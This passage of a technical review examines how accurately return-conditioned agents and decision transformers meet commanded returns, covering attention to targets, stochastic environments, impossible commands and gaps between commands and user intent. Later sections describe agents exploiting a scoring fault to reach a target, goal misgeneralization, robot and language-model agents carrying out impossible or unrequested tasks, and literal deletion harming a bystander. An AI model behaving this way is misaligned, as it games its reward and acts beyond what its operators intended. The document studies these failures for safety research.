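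The error bars in Sawala's plots show the standard error over 10 episodes, which is the standard deviation divided by √10. Anyone who reads them as the range of likely outcomes will underestimate the spread by a factor of about three.

### The LunarLander result of 2019

The early evidence for the second premise came from the LunarLander agent whose returns rose and fell with the command. Srivastava and colleagues gave the trained agent a series of desired returns, ran 100 episodes for each and averaged the results. The correlation of about 0.98 is between the desired returns and these averages. The later stages of training used mostly episodes close to the maximum return, so the agent must have retained what it learned early on about getting low scores.

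The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because it relates commanded returns to average returns without measuring how far apart they are or how much individual returns vary. The experiment also varied only the desired return. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which horizon belongs with which return, and on LunarLander they used the horizon from the end of training throughout. Some of the misses at low returns may therefore come from combinations of return and horizon that the agent had rarely encountered.

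Some agents also failed to produce very low returns on command. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to chance in training, though the replay buffer's bias towards the best episodes makes such failures more likely.

### Scarce attention to the target

A more basic problem with decision transformers is that they can give little weight to the returns-to-go. A transformer combines the entries in its input by taking weighted averages. The weights, called attention scores, are never negative and sum to one, so more weight on the states leaves less for the returns-to-go. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) examined a decision transformer trained on recordings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When the model chose an action, its first attention layer put most of the weight on states and very little on the returns-to-go.

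They also tracked the return-to-go over whole episodes. If the agent hits its target exactly, it reaches zero at the last step. With the decision transformer, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line whatever the target, and finished far below zero. The robot kept collecting reward at the same rate after reaching the commanded total.

Their remedy separates the returns-to-go from the states and actions and feeds them back in by two routes. One is an attention layer that looks only at returns-to-go. Its weights still sum to one, but none can leak away to the states. In the other, the return-to-go at each step *j* sets a scale γ and a shift β for the state at that step:

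$$s_j' = (1 + \gamma_j) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(s_j) + \beta_j$$

where norm puts the features of the state on a common scale. (The same formula applies to actions.) This is a multiplicative design, like the gated layers that made upside-down agents more reliable. The training objective stays the same, and the model still learns to predict the recorded action.

Tanaka and colleagues tested the model on twelve data sets from simulated robots and on four Atari games. For each, they spaced seven target returns evenly across the range from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of the data, then rescaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest 100. On the Ant recordings used for the diagnosis, the average absolute error fell from 23.2 to 3.5. With the decision transformer's error set to 1, the full model's error was 0.15, compared with 0.19 without the attention layer and 0.42 without the scale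 and shift.

The new model's error was 44.6% lower than the decision transformer's over all the robot tasks, and 65.5% lower on Atari. Much of the Atari reduction comes from one game, Qbert, where the decision transformer missed the target by 184.1 on average, nearly twice the range of targets, and the new model missed by 40.7.

The new design hardly helped on one data set, which came from a half-trained agent controlling HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. The error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues point to the very uneven distribution of returns in that data set. A network learns what a target means from episodes that achieved it, so improving how the target passes through the network does not make up for missing episodes.

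### Putting targets in order

The gap between the target and the obtained return persists in later variants of the decision transformer. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, compared several variants over a fine grid of targets and found large gaps throughout. On HalfCheetah, the obtained return hardly changed with the target. They suggest that these models learn to associate certain numbers with certain actions without learning that a larger number should bring a larger return.

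Their method, Q-Align DT, builds that ordering into training. It needs a critic, a second network that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The requirement is that the critic's estimate for the chosen action never falls as the target return *R* rises:

$$\frac{\partial\, Q\big(s, \pi(s, R)\big)}{\partial R} \ge 0$$

Computing this derivative directly is slow, so the training program checks it by trial:

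1. The model reads a recorded sequence and predicts an action, *â*.
2. The program adds the same random number δ to every return-to-go in the sequence, and the model predicts again, giving *â*(δ).
3. The critic scores both actions.
4. If the target went up and the score went down, or the reverse, the program adds a penalty equal to the difference between the scores. If the order is right, there is no penalty.

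In symbols, for each step,

$$L_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} \big|Q(s, \hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s, \hat a)\big| & \text{if } \operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,\big(Q(s, \hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s, \hat a)\big) < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The total loss is the usual supervised loss plus this penalty times a weight.

Suppose the program raises the target by 200. If the critic's score drops from 1,500 to 1,450, the penalty is 50. If the score instead rises to 1,510, the penalty is zero, even though the expected return rose by only 10. The penalty enforces the order of outcomes but not their size, so an agent that always delivers half of what its operator asks for would never incur it. Any match in size has to come from the supervised loss, which ties each action to the return that followed it in the data. Yang and Zhang designed the penalty this way because critics trained on fixed data often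 estimate the size of returns poorly but still rank actions usefully.

To measure accuracy, they raised the target in steps of 100, ran 30 episodes at each target and averaged the results. The error is the root mean square difference between these averages and the targets, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random agent's score and 100 an expert's. Because the episodes are averaged first, the error does not include the variation between them. The table gives six of the nine data sets and the mean over all nine. "Medium" data come from a half-trained agent, "medium-replay" data from that agent's whole training history, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of half-trained and expert agents. Hopper has one leg and Walker2d has two. RADT is Tanaka and colleagues' model, and QT is a variant that also pushes towards high value.

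| Data set | Decision transformer | RADT | QT | Q-Align DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.79 | 17.55 | 21.24 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.22 | 25.23 | 28.07 | 12.36 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.93 | 50.15 | 28.25 | 17.80 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 18.88 | 10.15 | 63.71 | 6.84 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 16.92 | 8.18 | 21.39 | 11.70 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.38 | 6.49 | 39.69 | 10.10 |
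| Mean of all nine | 21.39 | 18.58 | 34.22 | 9.01 |

Q-Align DT more than halves the decision transformer's mean error, though RADT is still more accurate on the two Hopper data sets shown. Yang and Zhang also added a small network layer that blends neighbouring time steps. That layer alone reduced the decision transformer's mean error only to 19.27, while the alignment penalty alone reduced it to 12.76.

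Getting the order right also makes an agent easier to correct. Yang and Zhang took models trained to run on HalfCheetah and tested them on holding a given speed instead. They found by trial the target returns that worked best for the slowest and fastest speeds, then interpolated linearly to set the targets for speeds in between. Q-Align DT scored −142.3, where zero would be perfect. None of the other models trained on the same data and calibrated in the same way scored better than −754.7.

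Pei and colleagues go after the size of the error directly. At each step, their model generates many candidate actions from targets close to the commanded one, and a critic selects the candidate whose estimated value is nearest to the command. For a command *g* in situation *h*, the selected action *a* satisfies

$$\big|\,g - Q^*(h, a)\,\big| \le \rho + 2\varepsilon$$

where *Q*\* is the true value of the action, ρ is the gap between the command and the nearest candidate's true value, and ε is the critic's largest error on the candidates. More candidates shrink ρ but leave ε alone. On Walker2d, the average error was 12.0 with this selection step and 28.6 without it. On Hopper the figures were 10.4 and 12.9. The bound covers only one decision. Over an episode, critic errors and chance can accumulate, so Pei and colleagues expect a closer match "as a trend rather than a pointwise guarantee".

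### How the pursuit of value costs accuracy

QT has the highest mean error in the table, well above that of the plain decision transformer. The reason is in its training objective, which for a target *R* and a recorded action *a* minimises

$$\big\|\pi(s, R) - a\big\|^2 - \eta\, Q\big(s, \pi(s, R)\big)$$

The first term pulls the model towards the recorded action, while the second rewards any action with a higher estimated value, whatever the target. At a low target, the recorded action is mediocre, so the two terms conflict. The larger the weight η, the more the agent's outcomes cluster at the high end for every target.

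A conventional benchmark would not reveal this, because it reports only the best score. On the medium-expert data for Walker2d, QT scored 112.6 and the decision transformer 108.1, but QT's command error was more than three times as large. A developer who selects models by top score will tend to choose models that follow moderate commands less closely, and the best safety argument for these agents applies to moderate commands.

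Q-Align DT also uses a critic, but its penalty drops to zero once the order is right. When Yang and Zhang changed the penalty so that it kept rewarding a wider gap, training became unstable, and the top score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker2d. However, Yang and Zhang prove that if the data cover every action and the target exceeds every possible return, Q-Align DT acts like an idealised QT and picks the action with the highest estimated value.

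### Commands outside the range of the data

A target far above every return in the data requires the agent to extrapolate, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective does not constrain what the agent does there. In practice, the agent's behavior depends on the network. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network whose command is the average reward wanted per remaining step, using Walker2d recordings in which most episodes were poor. RvS's performance improved as the target rose to about the best return in the data and then collapsed, while the decision transformer's performance remained steady.

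Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the decision transformer stayed stable when given targets outside the range of its training data because it ignored them. They merged each state with its return-to-go into one input, so that the attention layers could not use one without the other. The modified model followed its targets closely but broke down once they left the range of the data, so the original's stability came from ignoring those targets.

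The range of targets tested may explain why two results for RADT conflict. On the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 1.8 for RADT and 7.2 for the decision transformer. In Yang and Zhang's test on the same data, RADT did much worse than the decision transformer, with an error of 50.15 against 30.93. The two tests use different scales, but that cannot reverse the order of the models. Tanaka and colleagues kept their targets between the bottom and top 5% of the data. Yang and Zhang raised the targets for each robot to the same maximum regardless of the training data set, and for HalfCheetah that maximum is well beyond the best medium-replay episodes. A model whose design forces it to use the target should be more accurate within the range of the data, but could easily be less accurate outside it. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the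 range of commands tested is also reported.

Sawala's plots for Ant show the same contrast. The returns in the training data end slightly below 4,800. For commands up to that level, a plain upside-down network achieved returns close to those commanded. For higher commands, its returns gradually declined and became less stable. The decision transformer's returns showed no alignment with its commands.

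An agent cannot deliver an impossible return, but it can respond predictably when asked for one. Ideally, the achieved return rises with the command up to the limit of the data and then levels off, so that an operator who asks for too much gets roughly the best return the data support. Nguyen and colleagues train for this by taking the best episodes, raising their targets above the highest return on record, and penalising the network if its actions change. They also show the network good episodes more often. Together these changes improved RvS by 18% and the decision transformer by 8% on the robot benchmarks. Pei and colleagues' selection rule tends towards the same result, because when the target is too high to reach, the candidate whose estimated value is closest to it is the one with the highest estimate.

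Falling back on familiar behaviour is less reassuring when the data are poor. In a navigation experiment in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), an agent given a return it had never seen "simply defaults to the behavior" in its data, which led it to the goal in one version of the task and away from it in another. (The paper's theorems relate the size of such misses to coverage and to the amount of chance in the environment.)

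### Different behaviour, same total

Even if every episode achieved exactly the commanded return, the operator would know only one number about the agent's behaviour. For example, in a ten-step episode where each step earns 0 or 1 point, 252 different reward sequences add up to 5, and many different action sequences may produce each one.

Some of these differences matter. LunarLander penalizes the craft at every step, but less as it nears the right position, then gives 100 points for a safe landing or −100 for a crash. A craft that loses 50 points on the way down and then crashes ends with −150, the same return as one that loses 250 points hovering and then lands safely, so a plot of returns doesn't distinguish the two episodes.

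The command also leaves open when the agent earns its return. Yang and Zhang noticed that their HalfCheetah agent sometimes put this off until late in the episode, which works over 1,000 steps but not when the episode ends after 200. Pei and colleagues' selection rule aims at a value that assumes the best possible play after the current action. In a deterministic environment with a perfect critic, exactly matching a low command would therefore mean choosing an action after which even the best play yields only that much. The agent would reach its modest total by first giving up better options and then collecting every point still available.

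Low commands can also lead to physical failures. When Yang and Zhang froze the critic instead of training it alongside the model, the mean error on the medium data sets rose from 9.19 to 28.04, mostly because of low commands. Under those commands, the robot often fell over within the first few steps and collected almost no return. This appears in the plot as a miss because the return was lower than commanded, but the same fall would have counted as a success if the command had been close to zero.

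## Commands under chance and outside the training data

The misses in the previous section came from causes engineers can work on, such as a network that gives too little weight to its target or a data set with few low returns. Chance is a harder problem, because in a random environment even an agent that has learned the behaviour function perfectly from unlimited data can fail to achieve what its operator commanded.

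### Luck in the training data

Suppose an agent can play safe, which always scores 1 point, or gamble, which scores 5 or −15 with equal chance. Every recorded episode with a return of 5 began with the gamble, so if the operator commands 5 points, the agent will gamble every time and lose an average of 5 points per episode. The data contain just as many episodes in which the gamble lost 15, but hindsight relabelling assigns those episodes the command "−15", so they don't affect the agent's response to "5".

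Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, add a smaller gamble that pays 1 or −6 with equal chance, for an average of −2.5. A random policy collects the data, so all three actions are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent takes the small gamble when commanded to obtain 1 point is

$$P(\text{small gamble} \mid 1) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 + 1 \cdot \tfrac13} = \frac13$$

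The big gamble never pays 1, so the safe action gets the remaining two thirds, and the average return is ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 ≈ −0.17. For a command of 5, the same calculation has only one term, and the big gamble gets a probability of 1:

$$P(\text{big gamble} \mid 5) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13} = 1$$

No agent could guarantee 5 points, and the big gamble offers the best chance of getting them. Failing to get 1 point is different, because the agent could get it every time by playing safe. It still takes the small gamble in a third of episodes, so one episode in six ends at −6.

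More data would not change these probabilities. Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. A decision transformer trained on 5 million frames performed no better than one trained on a twentieth as many, and its best win rate was about 57%. The problem had not shown up on the usual benchmarks because most are deterministic or nearly so.

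Schmidhuber anticipated this difficulty. Štrupl and colleagues point out that his 2019 proposal limited exact-return commands to deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns in random ones. Later implementations still used exact returns in random environments.

### Goals that luck does not affect

Paster and colleagues prove which goals escape the problem. Let *z* be a goal that some recorded episodes achieved. An agent that conditions on *z* will achieve it every time if and only if, at every step *t*,

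$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\ z \text{ achieved})$$

The left side is the chance of reaching state *s_t* given the episode so far. The right side is the same chance among only those episodes that went on to achieve the goal. If the two are equal, success had nothing to do with luck. The big gamble fails this test, because it wins half the time overall but every time among episodes that returned 5. The theorem assumes unlimited data and an agent that remembers the whole episode. (An earlier draft did without the memory, until Mengjiao Yang, Dale Schuurmans and colleagues found a counterexample.)

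In a random environment, returns seldom pass the test. Paster and colleagues therefore let the operator command an *average* return, using a method called ESPER:

1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters that reveal what the agent did but not how chance treated it.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A decision transformer trains as usual, except that each episode's label is its cluster's average instead of its own return.

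The sorting network learns by minimising

$$-\beta_1 \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_2 \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I)$$

where *I* is the cluster and the two β are fixed weights. The first term is small when the cluster helps to predict the agent's action. The second is small when a model of the environment predicts the next state badly even with the cluster as a clue.

In the gambling task, an ideal sorting puts each action in its own cluster, with average scores of −5, −2.5 and 1. Wins and losses from the same gamble then get the same label, and only the safe action matches a command of 1. ESPER averaged the full 1 point, while the ordinary decision transformer averaged −0.02 with its best target. In 2048, ESPER won up to 81% of games.

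Paster and colleagues also used Connect Four, against an opponent that plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player who only stacked pieces in that column. A win was worth 1 and a loss −1. A simple network commanded by return averaged 0.24 at best, while the same network commanded by ESPER's averages reached 0.99.

Commanding an average return does not control how widely individual returns vary around it. For example, an ESPER agent commanded to get −5 takes the big gamble, and its actual return is always 10 away from the target. ESPER also needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to the choice of settings.

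Opponents cause a related problem, because a high return in the data may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier variant of the decision transformer replaces the return-to-go with a minimax return, the highest return the agent can secure against a worst-case opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that this value is accurate only if the game itself involves no chance, and seeks a method that works for games that do involve chance.

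### A bound on the miss

How far can the average return fall from the command? David Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a bound for episodes of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It has three conditions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the old policy's episodes achieve exactly the commanded return.
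- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has a usual reward and next state, and departs from them with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** After each step, the command falls by the reward just received.

If *c* is the average command at the start of an episode and *J* is the agent's average return, then with unlimited data

$$c - J \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

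(Applying the theorem to the reward 1 − *r* instead of *r* gives the same limit on overshooting.)

Suppose that one step in a thousand departs from the usual result and that a tenth of the old episodes achieved the commanded return. For a ten-step episode, the permitted error is 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points out of a possible 10, which is a useful guarantee. At about 83 steps, the permitted error reaches the maximum possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing for longer episodes. At 100 steps, for example, the permitted error is 120 points out of a possible 100. The simulated robots of the previous section run for up to 1,000 steps, and at that length a permitted error of 10% would require departures no more often than once in 120,000 steps.

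The conditions are also hard to meet exactly. The running subtraction satisfies consistency, but the cap that Srivastava and colleagues put on the desired return violates it whenever the cap takes effect. Coverage is even harder to achieve, because a robot's return is a decimal number that hardly ever repeats. α is therefore close to zero, and accuracy depends on how well the network generalises between similar returns.

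When the bound is empty, the theorem no longer rules out a miss, though the agent may still meet its command. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples where misses of this order do occur. In one, the data contain two actions equally often. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, and the second gives 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0. An agent commanded to reach 0.99 takes the first action, but if the command is raised to 1, it takes the second and its average return drops from 0.99 to 0.01.

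Lowering the command would fix that case, but not their next example. In it, a good action earns 1 point 99% of the time, a bad action earns 1 point 1% of the time, and the old policy took the bad action in 99% of episodes. The old policy took the bad action often enough to exactly offset its low success rate, so an agent commanded to obtain 1 point picks each action half the time. The only other return in the data is 0, and commanding 0 makes the agent choose the bad action almost always.

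Coverage can also be very poor in a deterministic environment. High returns usually require many good choices in a row, and if the old policy rarely makes them, the chance of recording the whole sequence shrinks exponentially with its length. In an example from the same paper, the agent learns to prefer the better of two routes only from commands for more than *H*/2 points. With 20 steps, at most one recorded episode in ten billion earns that much, even though each action along the way is common.

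Conventional algorithms that learn a value function avoid this because they can join the good beginning of one episode to the good end of another. Return-conditioned learning cannot do this in general, even with infinite data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, also describes this weakness. An operator may therefore ask for a return that is possible in the environment, and whose parts the agent has seen in separate episodes, and still not get it.

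### When another round of training makes the agent worse

The discussion so far has assumed fixed data. Upside-down reinforcement learning keeps collecting new episodes, but these need not correct the errors. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a one-step example.

The agent starts in state 0 and receives a randomly chosen command to be in either state 0 or state 1 after one step. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability *p* and otherwise to state 1. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability *p* and otherwise to state 0. If *p* is above one half, the best policy is to take the action with the same number as the commanded state, which succeeds with probability *p*.

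Suppose the agent already has this policy and trains on its own episodes. Since both commands are equally common, so are both actions. Of the episodes that end in state 1, a fraction *p* began with action 1 and the rest began with action 0 and a slip. Relabelling treats all of them as correct responses to "reach state 1". After training, the agent therefore takes the matching action only with probability *p*, and its chance of success is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

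| *p* | Success rate of the best policy | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Further rounds of training don't change the result. "Diverge" in the paper's title means that training settles on a suboptimal policy even when it starts from an optimal one.

The problem arises because relabelling discards the original command. If the agent aimed for state 0 and slipped into state 1, the episode becomes a training example for reaching state 1. One fix is to keep only the episodes that achieved the command the agent was given. Štrupl and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that the procedure then becomes reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm that does converge to the optimum. With *p* = 0.6 and a random start, the probability of the matching action rises to 0.60, 0.69 and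 0.77 over the first three rounds. But this fix throws away the failed episodes, and relabelling was attractive because it used them.

The standard replay buffer keeps only the best episodes, which can help or hurt. The 2025 paper describes an environment in which moderate returns are easy to get, but high returns are rare even with perfect play, and attempts to get them often end badly. In that environment, the buffer steers the agent towards the attempts that happened to succeed. In the gambling task, the buffer would fill up with winning gambles.

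In their 2025 paper's main results, Štrupl and colleagues show that one round of training in a deterministic environment makes the agent optimal at fulfilling commands that can come up and that it can meet. If the environment is slightly random, the agent's overall success rate stays close to optimal after any finite number of rounds. They extend this second result to unlimited training if the starting situations already include every relevant combination of state and command, or if each such combination has a single best action. They also prove it without either condition for a modified algorithm that mixes a little random action into every policy, though the mixing keeps the agent slightly short of the optimum. All these results assume a finite environment, unlimited data and a learner that makes no approximation errors.

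Stability can fail in stochastic environments. Štrupl and colleagues construct some in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes the success rate jump. This matters when testing an agent in a simulator, because a simulator's probabilities never exactly match those of the real machine.

Even in a nearly deterministic environment, only the agent's success rate is stable. When several actions fulfil a command equally well, a tiny change in the environment can shift the agent from one to another, and this could matter more for safety than the stable success rate. In the toy environment of the first section, for example, if a2 gave 2 points, the agent could obtain 2 points in one step by two routes, only one of which goes through the state where somebody might get hurt.

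### How much chance is tolerable

The usual defence of these agents is that many practical environments are only mildly random. Štrupl and colleagues make this point about the early successes of upside-down reinforcement learning, which included simulated robots with small amounts of noise. In the table above, the method loses one percentage point at *p* = 0.99, which supports their point.

Agents can also correct for luck, because each reward they receive is subtracted from the command for the remaining steps. This works as long as the agent can handle the new command. If the gambling agent has to collect 2 points over two rounds and loses 6 in the first, its next command is to collect 8 points in one round, which no action can achieve.

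A more general defence comes from Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Russo proves that imitating only the successful episodes, if the learner does it exactly, never lowers the chance of success below that of the policy that produced the data. For a single decision, the relative gain is

$$\frac{V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q}{\text{mean of } Q}\right)^2$$

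where *V* is the chance of success and *Q* is the chance of success after each action, with actions weighted by how often the old policy took them. Over longer episodes, the gain is at least this large.

In the gambling task with a command of 1, the three values of *Q* are 0, ½ and 1, and the formula gives a relative gain of two thirds. The chance of obtaining exactly 1 point does rise by two thirds, from ½ to ⅚. The theorem is also compatible with the fall from 60% to 52% in the two-state example. Relabelling pools the episodes from both commands, and the pooled policy takes each action half the time and succeeds half the time. A success rate of 52% is a relative gain of 4% over that policy, the same gain the formula gives.

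When exact conditioning scores poorly on Russo's measure, the new policy differs very little from the old one. For example, if two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on success achieves only 1% of the possible improvement. This failure is fairly benign, and a developer can detect it by comparing the two policies.

But the guarantee covers only the chance of meeting the command, not how much the agent loses when it misses. When the operator commands 5 points, the chance of success rises from one sixth to one half, while the average return falls from about −2.2 to −5. Russo finds the same trade-off when success means beating a threshold. In one example, 99 actions have an average return of 0.5, with most results near 0 or 1, and one action reliably returns about 0.9. A fairly high threshold selects the reliable action, but a very high one favours the volatile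 actions, which occasionally return close to 1, and performance drops below that of the old policy. This supports using moderate targets, though the small gamble shows that a moderate target is not always enough.

Whether an environment counts as mildly random also depends on what the agent can observe, because anything hidden from it, including other people's intentions, acts like chance. Paster and colleagues give several examples of random tasks, namely conversation, driving and navigating unfamiliar surroundings. Russo notes that writing text is an exception, because the next state is just the old text plus the word the model chose. A language model that only writes therefore avoids this kind of randomness, but one that calls tools or negotiates with people does not.

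### Impossible commands

Some commands specify an outcome that cannot happen, such as 3 points in the gambling task. A neural network responds to these with a guess, as it does for the gaps in the toy environment's table, and nothing marks the output as a guess. In their theory, Štrupl and colleagues fill such gaps with a random choice among all actions.

A simple warning system would count how often the recorded episodes achieved the commanded return from the current state. A count of zero would flag the command of 3, but it would also flag possible returns that the old policy never reached. It would miss the command of 5, which is common in the data but fails half the time. An operator would most like to know the probability that this agent will fulfil this command, which is ⅚ for 1 point, ½ for 5 and zero for 3. That probability is a value function, which upside-down reinforcement learning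 was designed to do without, so it would have to come from a separate model.

Recent experiments on impossible commands mostly involve robots and language-model agents, which take commands in words. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested robot models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. They gave two of the models impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither model held still in any of its 200 episodes. One completed a task nobody had asked for in 61% of its episodes, and the other did so in 73%. Both models carried out feasible instructions more than 90% of the time, so testing only those instructions would have made them look obedient.

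Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every instruction comes with a demonstration of the task and no example shows the robot declining to move. They tried three remedies, mainly on inputs that contain no task, such as an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx":

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction never kept any of the six models still. It made three of them complete more unrequested tasks, and one nearly stopped carrying out real instructions, with its success rate falling from 75.5% to 1%.
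- A gate compared the robot's first planned movements with those it would make under an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the difference was no larger than noise. This worked at least 96% of the time on five models. On π0.5 it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" trials.
- Further training on examples of holding still stopped one model from completing tasks when given none. But the arm often drifted in two of three training runs, and when an instruction named an object that wasn't there, the model still moved every time and completed some task in 66–70% of episodes.

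The retrained model had learned to recognize empty instructions, not to judge whether a task is possible. The gate has a similar limit. It checks only whether the instruction makes a difference, so an impossible instruction that changes the robot's first movements would pass.

Language-model agents can make the same mistake. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out an instruction to set an air conditioner to 160°F. Another, built on Claude Sonnet 4, scrolled endlessly through YouTube results looking for a video uploaded 46 years ago. Both models are old by now, but developers have little reason to fix the problem because standard tests mainly reward persistence and completed tasks, as *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) points out. The paper proposes measuring how often an agent carries on with an impossible task.

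Recognising that a task is impossible may not be enough either, because the agent also has to act on that recognition. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) therefore measures an agent's belief that a task is feasible separately from its decision to proceed. Its test cases include "traps", in which the agent can discover the obstacle only after starting work. Checking the command beforehand would miss these, so the agent has to be able to stop partway through.

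## User intent and what a command leaves out

An agent can carry out a command exactly and still do something its operator would have forbidden, because most commands leave a lot unsaid. This could not happen if the third premise, that the command expresses what the user wants, were true.

### The command, the user and everyone else

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" as an example of a request that nobody can judge without knowing the project. The instruction literally covers every file in the directory whose name ends in ".tmp", but the user presumably wants to clear out junk without losing anything useful. If a colleague has been keeping an unfinished draft in one of those files, deleting it harms the colleague, who never gave a command.

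Write *C* for the outcomes that fulfil the command, *W* for the outcomes the user would accept, and *G* for those that are acceptable to everyone else affected. An accurate agent guarantees an outcome in *C*. To get from there to safety, one needs

$$C \subseteq W \cap G$$

which means that every way of fulfilling the command has to be acceptable to the user and to everyone else. Short commands rarely come close. Agents still behave acceptably much of the time, because they don't pick from *C* at random, and training makes some ways of fulfilling a command far more likely than others. The safety of a command therefore depends on training data that the user may never have seen.

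Longer commands shrink *C*, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues argue that even the most capable model can't resolve some ambiguities, because the prompt doesn't contain the necessary information, such as what this user considers off limits. They cite work in which letting agents ask the user questions improved task success by up to 74%. Users can also be wrong about what serves their own goals. In the MicroRTS experiments, for example, obeying a command could turn a win into a loss.

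### A return command inherits errors in the reward

When the command is a return, such as "obtain 200 points", *C* contains everything that earns that score, including behaviour that exploits a fault in the scoring. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term *goal misspecification* for cases where the training objective fails to capture what people intended, so that pursuing it does harm. A target return can't fix this because it is measured on the same faulty scale. Under hindsight relabelling, an episode that earned 200 points by exploiting the fault even enters the training data as a correct example of how to earn 200 points.

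Suppose that a camera scores a tidying robot, and that a software fault adds a point whenever the robot waves a box in front of the lens. The robot exploits the fault in 1% of the recorded episodes, and half of those end on exactly 150 points. Of the honest episodes, 2% end on 150. If an operator commands 150 points, an agent that has learned the data perfectly will exploit the fault with probability

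$$P(\text{fault} \mid 150) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.20$$

That is twenty times as often as in the data, and the command is moderate. Moderate targets protect against faults that give enormous rewards, but much less against a fault that gives reward in small, adjustable amounts, since the agent can use it to reach any total and the running subtraction indicates when to stop.

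### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

Even a flawless reward doesn't ensure that the agent learns the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that could do the intended task in a new situation, or could learn to with a little tuning, but whose behaviour there fits a different goal that was also consistent with their training. The definition excludes agents that simply stop working.

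In the researchers' main example, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, a scripted expert visited the spheres in the correct order alongside the agent, which learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this partner past every obstacle and kept losing points. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost fewer points.

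The agent in this experiment received its past rewards as an input, so evidence of failure was available at every step. A decision transformer has much the same evidence in its return-to-go, which rises after every penalty. But this information doesn't help if the agent never needed it in training.

A command input doesn't rule out this kind of failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a game in which the agent receives a reward only for collecting a coin. In training the coin always lay at the end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the end. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and a command-conditioned agent learns from successful and failed runs. It will associate "10 points" with running to the end and "0 points" with stopping short. In every training level, its behaviour changes with the command and the outcome matches. If somebody moves the coin onto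 a side platform, the agent commanded to earn 10 points runs past it. The command controls whether the agent heads for the end of the level, but the agent never learned that the points came from the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that standard training is vulnerable when situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. If the coin lies elsewhere in one level out of a hundred, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1% of the available reward, so training does little to correct it. The paper instead proposes minimising the worst expected shortfall from the best possible return, so that rare levels count as much as common ones. It proves that this training is robust even if it only approximately reaches that minimum. More varied data can also help. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes in which monsters were nearly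 always around, and it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed them all. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem.

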